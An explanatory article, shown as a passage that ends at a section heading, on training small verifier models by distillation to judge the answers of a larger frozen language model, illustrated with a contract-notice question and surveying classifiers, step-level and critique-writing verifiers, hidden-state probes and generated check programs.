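# Checking a Large Language Model with a Smaller Verifier Trained on Its Reasoning

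## What a verifier does and where the idea came from

A verifier is a model that reads a question and a proposed answer and judges whether the answer is correct, without access to the true answer. Developers and researchers use verifiers because large language models' wrong answers often look much like their correct ones. One approach pairs a large model, which its user cannot alter, with a much smaller verifier that learned to judge answers by training on reasoning that a larger model wrote.

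Suppose a company has 10,000 questions about its contracts. It sends each question, with the contract attached, to a large language model that it rents from a developer. One question asks how much notice a supplier must give before ending an agreement. The model writes out its steps, finds thirty days in clause 12, and gives that as its answer. The answer is wrong because an amendment at the back of the contract changed the period to sixty days. A second, much smaller model, called the verifier, then reads the question, the steps and the answer, and accepts or rejects the answer.

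The large model is the *checked model*. It is *frozen*, meaning that its weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) do not change, because the company has no access to them. The text of its steps is a *reasoning trace*. The small model is the *verifier*, and its decision to accept or reject, or the score behind that decision, is the *verdict*. Many verifiers also write out their reasons, such as that the amendment overrides clause 12, and this text is the *critique*. Sixty days is the *ground truth*, the correct answer known from a source independent of both models (here, a lawyer who read the whole contract). All of this happens at *inference time*, while the models are in use and not in training. When the verifier rejects an answer, the company can send the question to a stronger model, a tool or a person, which is called *escalation*.

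The company had to train the verifier before using it. It gave a larger model, the *teacher*, a batch of contract questions with proposed answers, collected the reasoning that led to each verdict, and trained the small model to produce similar text. Training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one is called *distillation*. The teacher may be the model being checked or another model, possibly one from the same *model family*, which is a group of models from one developer that share a base or training data.

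A verifier can go wrong in two directions, and each has its own rate:

- *false-acceptance rate* = wrong answers that the verifier accepts ÷ all the checked model's wrong answers
- *false-rejection rate* = correct answers that the verifier rejects ÷ all the checked model's correct answers

If the checked model is usually right, a verifier that accepts everything agrees with the ground truth most of the time. Its false-acceptance rate is still 100%, because that rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Computing either rate requires ground truth, so the company would have to pay lawyers to answer at least a sample of the questions.

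Terms vary from paper to paper. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) calls the false-acceptance rate the blind-spot rate. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms type-I and type-II errors, and counts these errors against a costlier check, such as human inspection, whose verdict it treats as authoritative. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of correct answers that a verifier accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects, which are the complements of the two error rates.

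Some of a verifier's misses are scattered, but others form a *blind spot*, a kind of error it regularly accepts, such as overlooking an amendment. A *shared error* is a mistake that two models both make on the same item more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. If two models each get a tenth of the items wrong independently, both will be wrong on about a hundredth of them, so a much larger overlap points to a common cause. A verifier can therefore do very well on randomly chosen errors and still miss the ones that the model it checks tends to make. For this reason, *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) says false acceptance must be measured on that model's real errors, not invented ones.

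### Three arrangements that look similar

The company could instead ask the model to check its own answer, but results have been discouraging. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a model that critiqued and revised its own answers, without outside feedback, became less accurate on grade-school mathematics than it was on the first attempt. Asking the model the same question several times and looking for agreement measures how stable its answer is, but a stable answer can still be wrong, because a model that misreads a question tends to misread it the same way each time.

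*Verification Mirage* (2026) isolated the problem using medical questions about images. Six models judged a pool of wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written each one. Even after an adjustment for each judge's general leniency, every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than the others', with odds of acceptance between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. Most models in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) also failed to correct errors in their own output, but corrected the same errors when they came from outside. A separate verifier is a different model, but it may not be very different if it was taught by the model it checks.

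Companies more often use distillation to produce a small model that answers the questions itself, so that they can stop paying for the large one. Rajput and colleagues tried something similar. A smaller, cheaper model answered first, a larger, stronger model checked the answers, and the smaller model then trained on the corrections, which made it worse in their runs. Because their verifier is the larger model, the reverse of the contract case, their measurements may not apply to a smaller verifier.

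The tool most easily confused with this kind of verifier is a grader that is given the correct answer, because researchers call it a verifier too. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (weights) receives the question, the correct answer and the predicted answer, and replies yes or no. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses such "reference-based" verifiers to supply the reward signal when training other models. Comparing "thirty days" with "sixty days" takes no legal skill, so a grader's accuracy at that comparison gives little indication of how the same model would do without the correct answer. A grader also needs the correct answers in advance, and a company that had them for all 10,000 questions would have no reason to ask the questions.

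### From scores to written critiques

The modern idea is usually traced to an OpenAI paper, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The language models of the day could not solve all of them, though a bright middle-school pupil should be able to. Simply making the models bigger looked impractical, because a rough extrapolation suggested that a model fine-tuned (trained further) on the full training set would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to solve 80% of the problems.

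They instead fine-tuned a model to write solutions, had it write 100 for each training problem, and labelled each one as correct or incorrect by its final answer. They then trained a verifier on those labels to output the probability that a solution was correct. On a new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one with the highest verifier score. Using two models of 6 billion parameters each, this method slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model of 175 billion parameters. They estimated that the gain was roughly equivalent to a thirtyfold increase in model size.

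The 175-billion-parameter model generated one solution per problem, while the 6-billion-parameter model generated a hundred and its verifier checked them all. If the solutions were about equally long, the smaller system used roughly seven times as much computation per problem. Its advantage was that it had fewer parameters and so took less computation to train.

This first verifier also differed from the one in the contract case in nearly every respect. It was normally as large as the model it checked, it learned from ground-truth labels without a teacher, and it returned a number without reasons. It ranked a hundred candidates, whereas the contract verifier has to accept or reject one. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that their labels counted a solution as correct even if it reached the right answer by bad reasoning. When they varied the sizes of the solver and the verifier separately,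 a large solver with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. They took this as a sign that the verifier may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" rather than a thorough check. Performance also began to fall with more than about 400 candidates, which they attributed to the growing risk of including wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

A score of 0.9 gives no reasons that a reader could dispute. In 2022 another OpenAI group, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, trained models on critiques that people had written of short summaries, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Human evaluators who had the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. The group also compared a model's ability to tell that an answer was flawed with its ability to describe the flaw. They found no clear trend of the second ability catching up with the first as models grew,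 and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express in their critiques.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, combined the two lines of work. Their verifier writes a critique of a solution and is then asked whether the solution is correct. Its score is the probability it gives to the answer "Yes". In one of their examples, a customer buys two services at $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution took $10 as the price of the pair, so it gave a discounted price of $8 instead of $16. An older kind of verifier scored this solution 0.999. The new verifier's critique gave the correct price, and its average score over 32 critiques was 0.0015. In a harder algebra problem, the critique also found the arithmetic error, but the average score was 0.438, only just low enough to reject the solution.

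The models in that study are similar to those in the contract case. The verifier was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the critiques it trained on and the solutions it checked. Choosing among several solutions by the verifier's score raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. Later work has qualified the benefit of writing out the reasoning. For verifiers of computer code, *Aletheia* (2026) found that long reasoning traces help steadily more as the verifier gets larger, so small verifiers benefit less from them.

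### The case for and the case against

The case for using a small distilled verifier rests on four claims: checking an answer can be easier than producing it, a small verifier takes little compute to run, it needs no access to the checked model's weights, and a person can read the reasons it gives.

The claim that checking is easier than generating matters most, since without it there would be little reason to expect a small model to judge a large one. Cobbe and colleagues more or less assumed it, and OpenAI's public summary of their work repeats that verification is "often a simpler task than generation". Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Computer scientists see the same pattern in problems such as the Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly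 once. A proposed route is easy to check, but finding one may take an enormous search. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) extends this to language models by proving that a model can learn to verify answers while its chance of producing a correct one rises by at most a constant factor.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) warns that the phrase covers several things. Recognising a name on a list is easier than recalling it because of how memory works. Checking a route is easier than finding one because it takes less computation. Someone may also be able to pick the better of two poems without being able to write either, but that is a matter of taste, and it is hard even to measure who is right.

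*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence from difficult mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to olympiad problems and then judged their own solutions step by step, and human experts marked both the solutions and the judgments. On nearly every problem, the share of steps a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. A model that approved every step would have scored the same on both measures, so the higher score shows that the models caught real errors. However, these were very large models checking their own output, so the result may not hold for a small verifier.

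The advantage also doesn't hold for every task. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives one reason. When a question has many correct answers, a solver needs to find only one, while a checker may have to distinguish all of them from wrong answers. On the contract question, the verifier seems to have the advantage when it rejects an answer but not when it accepts one. It can reject "thirty days" once it finds the amendment, but to accept an answer with good reason, it has to establish that nothing elsewhere in the contract overrides the clause, which means reading about as much as the checked model did.

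The other three claims are simpler. A small verifier can greatly reduce computation. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, distilled the combined scores of a group of much larger verifiers into one model of 400 million parameters. It kept 98.7% of the group's accuracy and cut the computation needed for verification by up to 99.97%. A verifier such as the one Zhang and colleagues built needs only the text of the question and the solution, so it can check a model that a customer can reach only through a paid service. Finally, the company's lawyer can confirm or dismiss a written critique such as "see the amendment" more quickly than a bare score, because the lawyer knows where to start.

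There are three objections to this. The first is that the verifier inherits the teacher's errors. If the teacher habitually overlooks amendments, it will approve answers that overlook them, and the verifier will learn to do the same. The danger is greatest when the teacher and the model being checked are the same or belong to the same family. Rajput and colleagues attribute this to similar training, which leads models to accept the same reasoning.

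Another objection is that a small model is too weak to catch subtle errors, which are most of the errors a strong model makes. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models as both solvers and verifiers and found that errors by strong solvers are harder to detect than errors by weak ones. In the olympiad study by Pandit and colleagues, the weaker verifiers marked nearly every step as correct.

The last objection is that the verifier alone writes the critique, so the critique may misdescribe the checked model's error. For example, the verifier may correctly reject "thirty days" but attribute the error to the checked model ignoring the amendment, when the model had read the amendment and treated it as applying to a different supplier. The lawyer would then misunderstand what had gone wrong.

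## Choosing what the verifier reads and what it returns

A critique can mislead the lawyer, and a verifier takes far longer to write one than to read an answer. It can instead return a single score, a score for each step, or the results of a small program. It can read the final answer, the reasoning trace, or numbers from inside the checked model. These choices determine how much access to the checked model the company needs, what each check costs, and what a person can learn from a rejection.

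### Scores and critiques

The simplest option is a classifier, which reads the question and the whole solution once and returns one number. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) builds one from a language model with 1.5 billion parameters by replacing the layer that chooses the next word with a small network that outputs a number, then training it to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. On one graphics processor, this classifier scored 32 solutions to a competition problem in 1.66 seconds, while the 32-billion-parameter model took about 24 minutes to write them. A classifier needs only text from the model it checks, and the paper even removes that model's long preliminary thinking and gives the classifier only the final write-up. However, a person can't tell from a low score what is wrong with the solution.

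The scores were also not good enough to rely on alone. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 solutions gave the right answer 60.8% of the time. Choosing the most common answer, which requires no verifier, gave 66.6%. Choosing the answer whose solutions had the highest total score gave 68.8%. The contract company gets only one answer per question, so it could not count answers or add up scores across solutions.

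A step-level verifier, which researchers call a process reward model, scores each step of the reasoning trace. The lowest step score usually becomes the score for the whole answer, so one low-scoring step is enough to reject it. This takes about as much compute as a classifier and shows the lawyer which step to check, though not what is wrong with it. But each extra step gives the verifier another chance to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, it will accept about 90% of correct five-step solutions but only about 55% of correct thirty-step ones.

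*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of verifier trained from the same base models. Two were classifiers and two wrote critiques. One of each type judged the whole answer, and the other judged it step by step. In mathematics, the step-level classifier beat the whole-answer classifier, as earlier research had found, and both critique writers beat both classifiers. Across 14 subjects, including law and health, the step-level classifier lost its advantage and the step-level critique writer did worst. The whole-answer critique writer did best overall.

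They give two main reasons. First, a long solution can recover from a mistake. In a set of mathematics solutions that people had marked step by step, 15.3% contained a wrong step but still ended with the right answer, and the step-level verifiers judged these especially badly. Rejecting such a solution is a mistake only if the company cares about the answer alone. A lawyer who has to defend the reasoning might prefer the rejection. Second, step-level training needs a label for every step, and hiring experts in law or medicine to label them is expensive. For the 14 subjects, the step labels came from a larger language model, which also makes mistakes. When Lee and colleagues deliberately corrupted step labels in a mathematics dataset, the step-level classifier got much worse.

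Other researchers have tried to improve the step-level approach. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes learning step scores using only whether the final answer was right. On a standard set of 500 competition problems, this method beat five existing step-level methods, two of which did worse on average than a majority vote. *ContextPRM* (2025) reports gains outside mathematics from training the verifier to judge how coherently a step follows from its context, instead of whether the step is correct in isolation. Checking less often may also help. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025), checking every fourth step on AIME problems reached about the same peak accuracy as checking every step, with less computation.

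A critique writer, such as the verifier that Zhang and colleagues built, reads the same text but writes out its reasons before deciding, which makes it slower. In tests by Lee and colleagues, a critique writer took 0.0571 seconds per solution, about 114 times as long as the 0.0005 seconds taken by a classifier of the same size.

On medical and legal exam questions, the slower critique writers clearly beat the classifiers, although the verifiers were larger than the models they checked (14 billion parameters, compared with 3 and 9 billion). The critique writers also needed less training data, which matters to a company that has to pay a lawyer for every label. When trained on one subject instead of all 14, they lost little accuracy, while the classifiers lost a lot. Some critique writers check a solution step by step, as in *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025). The one in *GenPRM* (2025)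 also writes and runs code to test a step, and uses the result in its verdict.

Most of these figures come from choosing among several solutions to the same problem, which is easier than the contract case. A verifier that scores every answer to a hard question too high can still pick the best one, but it would accept many wrong answers when judging them one at a time. Lee and colleagues also tested simple acceptance and rejection, and the whole-answer verifiers again did better outside mathematics.

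### How well the reasoning fits the answer

Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, reverses the usual order. An ordinary reasoning model takes a question and produces reasoning and then an answer. Korman's inverse model takes the question and the answer and predicts the reasoning. Its main purpose was to produce training data, but it turned out to work as a verifier too. The score is:

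*score* = log *q*(*C*, end | *P*, *A*) ÷ (|*C*| + 1)

*P* is the question, *A* is the checked model's answer, *C* is its reasoning trace, and |*C*| is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the trace. The function *q* is the probability that the inverse model assigns to the trace, including the marker that ends it, which accounts for the extra 1. The score is therefore the average log-probability per token, and it is high when the inverse model rates the trace as likely reasoning for that answer.

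For this to say anything about correctness, the inverse model has to treat good and bad reasoning differently. Training it only on traces that led to correct answers didn't achieve this. A trace is much longer than an answer, so the model learned to predict traces while largely ignoring the answer. Korman therefore had the checked model attempt each training problem 32 times and added a penalty:

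*penalty* = max(*m* − (*ℓ*<sub>+</sub> − *ℓ*<sub>−</sub>), 0)

The terms *ℓ*<sub>+</sub> and *ℓ*<sub>−</sub> are the average log-probabilities of the traces that led to correct and incorrect answers. The penalty is zero once *ℓ*<sub>+</sub> exceeds *ℓ*<sub>−</sub> by at least the margin *m*. Ground truth is therefore needed only to train the verifier. Checking a new answer also takes little compute, since the inverse model reads the trace only once.

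The best result came from Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four given numbers into an expression that equals a target. On puzzles where 32 attempts included both right and wrong answers, the inverse model picked a right one 96.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for a majority vote. On GSM8K, the grade-school math problems from the first verifier paper, the inverse model scored 76.5% and the majority vote 75.4%, a difference small enough to be noise. The inverse model did better on GSM8K problems where most attempts were wrong (38.3% compared with 19.3%), but it lost much of that gain by doing worse where most attempts were right.

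The Countdown result is less impressive than it looks, because picking the shortest trace got 86.9%. The model tends to write longer traces when it hasn't found a solution. A few lines of code could also check a Countdown answer perfectly by evaluating the expression. GSM8K is closer to the contract question because its answers are single numbers, which, like "thirty days", reveal little about the reasoning behind them. The verifier was a fine-tuned copy of the model it checked, with the same 0.6 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show that a small inverse model can judge a much larger one.

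### Reading the checked model's hidden states

All the verifiers so far work from text. Another kind uses *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that each layer of a language model computes for each token. These numbers may contain signs of an error that are hard to find in the text.

Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, built a verifier of this kind called LiLaVe. They took hidden states from five layers at each of the last 16 tokens of an answer, which makes 80 lists of numbers. A small classifier *M*, made of decision trees, estimates from each list the probability that the answer is correct, and LiLaVe averages the 80 estimates:

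*LiLaVe*(*y*) = (1/80) × Σ *M*(*h*<sub>*l*,*t*</sub>, *l*, *t*)

where *y* is the answer and *h*<sub>*l*,*t*</sub> is the hidden state at layer *l* and token *t*.

For answers from Llama 3.1 8B, LiLaVe scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 86% of the time on GSM8K and 88% on harder competition problems. Guessing would give 50%. The better of two text-reading verifiers with 8 billion parameters reached 88% and 90%, but it had trained on more than 250,000 examples, compared with 5,000 per benchmark for LiLaVe. Asking Llama to rate its own confidence gave only 68% and 79%.

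LiLaVe scored 1,319 answers in 3.4 seconds on a laptop once the hidden states had been extracted, while a text-reading verifier took nearly 20 minutes on a data-centre processor. The checked model has to run with either verifier, so Piotrowski and colleagues estimate that the whole process is at most twice as fast with LiLaVe. LiLaVe also doesn't always work well on new tasks. After training on competition problems, it scored 0.53 on simple linear equations, barely better than guessing.

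LiLaVe needs labelled answers, but LOVER, from Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*, does without them. LOVER adds "This is a true answer." to one copy of a solution and "This is a false answer." to another. A small network turns the checked model's hidden state for each copy into a probability, *p*<sub>true</sub> or *p*<sub>false</sub>, that the added statement holds. The solution's score is ½ × (*p*<sub>true</sub> + 1 − *p*<sub>false</sub>). In place of labels, the network learns from three rules of logic:

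- Exactly one of the two statements about a solution holds.
- Solutions with the same final answer are equally likely to be correct.
- Only one of the different final answers to a question is correct.

With Mistral 7B on GSM8K, LOVER reached 53.1% accuracy, compared with 43.8% for a majority vote and 61.2% for the same network trained with labels. On average, its accuracy was about 95% of the labelled version's. These results come from adding up the scores of solutions that share an answer. When Wang and colleagues used only the best score for each answer, LOVER was on average no more accurate than a majority vote, so the method seems to depend heavily on having several attempts at each question.

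The contract company can't use either method because it reaches the checked model through an API, which receives and returns text. The hidden states exist only on the developer's computers while the model is running, and the company can't recompute them without the weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out LOVER for such models.

APIs often withhold other useful information. In July 2025, Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's reasoning models on Azure listed token log-probabilities as unsupported. When OpenAI released the first of these models in September 2024, customers paid for reasoning tokens that the API did not show, as Willison noted in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. Step-level verifiers and inverse models need the reasoning trace, and if the API returns only a short explanation with the answer, they have only that to check.

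This problem has a partial workaround. Piotrowski and colleagues gave Phi-3.5-mini's answers to Llama 3.1 8B and used Llama's hidden states instead. The score on GSM8K stayed at 0.83, and on competition problems it fell only from 0.93 to 0.91. The company could do the same with any open model, but LiLaVe would then be a text-reading verifier like the others, because the open model's hidden states would reflect only what is in the text. The small loss suggests that most of what LiLaVe detects is in the text. However, Llama was larger than the model whose answers it read, whereas in the contract case the model reading the answers would be the smaller one.

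### Checks written as programs

A program gives the same verdict every time, and anyone who reads code can see its rules, but somebody has to write it. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses a language model to do this. The system starts with answers from the model being checked, each labeled right or wrong. A language model proposes several sets of short Python functions, each function testing one property of an answer. The system measures how closely each set's verdicts match the labels and picks a promising set. It then shows a language model examples of wrong answers that the set accepted and right answers that it rejected, and asks for up to three revisions. After 20 rounds, it keeps the set that best matches the labels. The final sets had one to six functions.

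The reported gains are large, but the starting points were close to useless. F1, which runs from 0 to 100, combines the share of the verifier's verdicts of one kind, such as "wrong", that are correct with the share of such cases it finds. When GPT-5.4 wrote checks for GPT-4.1's answers, F1 rose from 38.8 to 80.1 on AIME problems and from 30.1 to 85.1 on tasks that require a series of calls to outside software. GPT-4.1 solved 36.7% of the AIME problems, so a program that rejected every answer would also score 38.8 if the reported F1 is the average of the scores for right and wrong answers.

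The final scores also seem to come from the same labelled answers that guided the search, which makes them higher than they would be on new answers. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka applied the same programs to answers from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the AIME score fell only to 74.8, but the software-call score fell from 85.1 to 49.7.

The published code suggests why such checks might not transfer. The best set of AIME checks rejects any answer that contains the word "try" at least twelve times, and one of the functions for programming problems looks for words such as "probably" and "maybe". These are signs that one model is struggling, and another model may show different ones. The most important AIME function compares the final answer with a "reference answer". A language model must supply this reference from the problem and the response before the programs run, though it is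 instructed not to invent unsupported facts. If it solves the problem itself to get the reference, the program does little more than compare two models' answers.

The programs can also help the checked model directly. When GPT-4.1 could use the checks as tools, its score on a test of following detailed instructions rose from 34.7% to 51.7%. Rules in that test, such as a word limit, are easy to check with a program. On AIME, GPT-4.1 solved about four more problems out of 60.

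For the contract company, a program could confirm that the clause quoted in the answer appears in the contract, and flag the answer if it leaves out an amendment to that contract. The second check would have caught the "thirty days" error with very little computation. It would also flag many correct answers, because the program can't determine whether an amendment affects the notice period.

### Giving the verifier the contract

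Whichever type the company chooses, the verifier needs the contract, because general knowledge doesn't include how much notice this particular supplier must give. A verifier without the contract can judge only whether "thirty days" sounds plausible, which it does. To check the claim against the contract, the verifier has to find the passages about notice, recognise that one changes the other, and compare two numbers.

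This demands careful reading but much less stored knowledge, which suits a small model because it has less room to store facts. MiniCheck, a small model trained to check claims against documents, relies on the same idea. The verifiers in the legal and medical tests by Lee and colleagues had a harder task because they received the question and the solution but no source text, so they had to rely on stored knowledge of law and medicine. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how a small verifier would do when given the contract. Some legal knowledge still matters, for example if the law decides whether "days" means working days.

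Evidence also increases the computation each check requires. The computation needed to read a text grows at least in proportion to its length, and Montgomery and colleagues give a formula in which one part grows with the square of the length. If a solution has 1,000 tokens and the contract has 50,000, a classifier needs more than fifty times as much computation to read both as to read the solution alone. A verifier that writes critiques must read the same extra text, so the classifier's relative advantage in computation shrinks.

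The verdict also changes meaning, from "this answer is correct" to "this text supports the answer". The company might save money by using a search tool to select a few relevant passages for the verifier. If the search misses the amendment, clause 12 fully supports "thirty days" and the verifier will accept that answer. If the checked model worked from the same passages, both models will make the same mistake. It is safer to give the verifier the whole contract, or at least to run a separate search for the verifier.

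For this company, the best starting point seems to be a verifier that reads the whole contract and writes critiques, along with a few programs to catch simple mistakes. A classifier makes more sense if nobody will read the critiques. Lee and colleagues measured the times in the table per solution, without any source document.

| Verifier | How it reaches a verdict | What it needs from the checked model | Cost per check | What a person can read |
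|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Gives the whole answer one score | Text of the answer | Very low (0.0005 seconds) | A number |
| Step-level verifier | Scores each step and usually keeps the lowest score | Text with visible steps | Very low (0.0005 seconds) | Which step scored badly |
| Critique writer | Writes its reasons, then gives a probability of "Yes" | Text of the answer | About 114 times a classifier's (0.0571 seconds) | Written reasons |
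| Likelihood scorer | Measures how probable the reasoning is, given the answer | The full reasoning trace | Low (one reading of the trace) | A number |
| Hidden-state reader | Applies a small classifier to the model's internal numbers | Hidden states, which an API does not provide | Almost nothing once the hidden states are available | A number |
| Generated programs | Run short tests and combine the results | Text of the answer | Almost nothing to run, plus a language-model call to extract the inputs | The code, and which test failed |

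## Training the verifier on the larger model's reasoning

Small models are usually poor verifiers until they are trained for the job. The contract company could pay lawyers to write thousands of worked judgments, but it would rather have the teacher write most of them. The teacher can supply verdicts, critiques, its own solutions, or errors it invents on request, and a small model learns something different from each.

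### What the teacher can supply

Verdicts are the training data that takes the least compute to produce. The teacher takes a contract, a question and a proposed answer, and returns "accept", "reject" or a score. A small model trained on enough verdicts learns which patterns in the text go with rejection. But because the verdicts don't include reasons, it might learn that answers citing a single clause are often wrong without learning to look for amendments.

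A critique includes the reason for its verdict, as in "Clause 12 gives thirty days, the amendment replaces this with sixty, so the answer is wrong." The reason shows the student (the model in training) where to look and what to compare. However, a student can learn to copy the wording of a critique without learning the reasoning.

The teacher's own solutions show how to solve a problem, but they don't include a proposed answer to judge. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) describes training small models to answer questions from retrieved documents, using the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters improved a lot because they had been bad at interpreting what they retrieved. A contract verifier also needs to be able to interpret the text it retrieves.

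But a model that can solve problems can't necessarily judge someone else's solution. *Process Reward Models That Think* tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Its F1 score for judging solutions to olympiad problems was 5, compared with 39 for random guessing. More than half of its outputs contained no usable verdict. Some of the models in these tests repeated themselves until they ran out of space, and others started solving the problem from scratch.

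Finally, the teacher can create errors. Given a contract and the correct answer "sixty days", it could write a second version of the contract without the amendment, making "sixty days" wrong. Nobody has to label the two versions, because the way they were built determines which one supports the answer. However, the verifier learns to catch the errors a teacher would create, which may differ from those the checked model makes.

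Any API that returns text can provide verdicts, critiques and invented errors, but raw reasoning is harder to get because some APIs hide it. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) collected critiques from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in March 2025. They ruled out OpenAI's o-series reasoning models because the API hid their reasoning. They could have used DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but decided against it because it was too long-winded.

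A provider can return text to its customers and still restrict them from training other models on it, so the company should read its provider's current terms before collecting anything. A teacher with open weights makes both access and permission easier, because the company can run it on its own computers and keep all its output, and some of these models have permissive licences. For example, Saad-Falcon and colleagues list the reasoning model QwQ-32B under the Apache 2.0 licence.

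### The training loss

Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far its output is from the target. For a classifier, the usual loss is cross-entropy:

*classifier loss* = −[*s* log *p* + (1 − *s*) log(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the student's probability that the answer is correct. The target *s* is 1 for "accept", 0 for "reject", or a score in between. If the teacher's score is 0.9, the loss is 2.08 when the student's probability is 0.1, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 0.33 when it is 0.9. The last value is the lowest possible loss for that score, so the student does best by matching the teacher.

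A critique writer learns to predict the teacher's text one token at a time:

*critique loss* = −Σ log *π*(*c*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*, *a*, *c*<sub>1</sub>, …, *c*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

Here *x* is the question, *a* is the proposed answer, and *c*<sub>*t*</sub> is the *t*-th token of the teacher's critique, which ends with the verdict. The function *π* is the probability that the student assigns to that token given everything before it. A critique can run to a thousand tokens and contain only a handful of verdicts, so most of the loss comes from the other tokens. A student can therefore reduce its loss a great deal by learning to write like the teacher.

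*T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) uses a loss of this form. The model that the verifier will later check writes the solutions, and the teacher critiques them, so the verifier trains on the kinds of mistakes it will meet in use. The contract company can do the same by collecting answers from the model it plans to check.

Neither formula contains the ground truth. If the teacher gives "thirty days" a score of 0.9, the classifier's loss is lowest when the student gives it 0.9 too. The student therefore learns the teacher's mistakes unless something outside both models removes them.

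### ThinkPRM and its thousand critiques

ThinkPRM, the critique writer from *Process Reward Models That Think*, shows how this can work with very little data. The researchers built it in five steps:

1. They began with PRM800K, a public set of model-written solutions to mathematics problems in which people have marked each step as right or wrong.
2. They had QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, critique the solutions step by step and label each step "correct" or "incorrect". It wrote four critiques of each solution.
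3. They kept a critique only if all its step labels matched the human ones. It also had to follow the required format and be no longer than 4,096 tokens. They stopped at 1,000 critiques, which contained about 8,100 step labels and covered right and wrong solutions about equally.
4. They trained four models on these critiques, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The smallest took about half an hour on four graphics processors, and the largest took four and a half hours on one.
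5. In use, the verifier writes a critique and its probability of "yes" becomes the score, much as in the verifier that Zhang and colleagues built.

The table gives the results on about 1,000 solutions to olympiad problems. The three smaller models had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the "before" column shows how well they judged with that training alone.

| Model | F1 before | F1 after | Unusable outputs before | Unusable outputs after |
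|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 5.0 | 76.3 | 51.4% | 1.4% |
| 7 billion | 44.8 | 73.4 | 18.2% | 1.1% |
| 14 billion | 72.8 | 87.3 | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| 32 billion (the teacher) | 50.6 | 73.1 | 7.9% | 15.1% |

Some of the improvement came from learning to finish a critique and put the verdict where the software could find it. This makes the verifier more usable, but it isn't the same as better judgment. The wording of the instructions also made a big difference. Asking the untrained 14-billion-parameter model to look for the first wrong step raised its F1 from 72.8 to 77.7, and the same change raised the untrained teacher's F1 from 50.6 to 65.4. Compared with these higher scores, training added about 10 points for the 14-billion-parameter model and 8 for the teacher.

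The last row of the table is the most surprising. The largest "student" was the teacher itself, trained on its own critiques, and it still improved by more than 22 points. It can't have learned any mathematics from itself. What had changed was that the training set contained only the critiques that agreed with people's labels. The 14-billion-parameter student also did far better than its teacher, so ThinkPRM is not a simple case of a large model handing its ability down to a small one. (The researchers found the teacher hard to train with their economical method, which may explain why it remained behind.)

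The researchers also compared ThinkPRM with a classifier built on the same base model and trained on all of PRM800K, about 712,000 step labels, or 88 times as many as ThinkPRM had. ThinkPRM still beat the classifier by up to 8 points of F1. The researchers attributed this to the base model's existing ability to reason in text, which ThinkPRM uses when it writes critiques and the classifier mostly doesn't use.

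Both verifiers were trained only on mathematics, so they were also tested on other subjects, where they chose among several solutions. ThinkPRM led by 8 percentage points on graduate-level physics and by 4.5 on programming. The tests were small, with 86 physics questions and 200 programming problems, so these leads amount to about seven questions and nine problems.

Training the verifiers on 65,000 critiques instead of 1,000 made them better at choosing mathematics solutions but somewhat worse on the other subjects. A company that trains its verifier on thousands of supply contracts might likewise make it worse at reading leases.

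### Where ground truth enters

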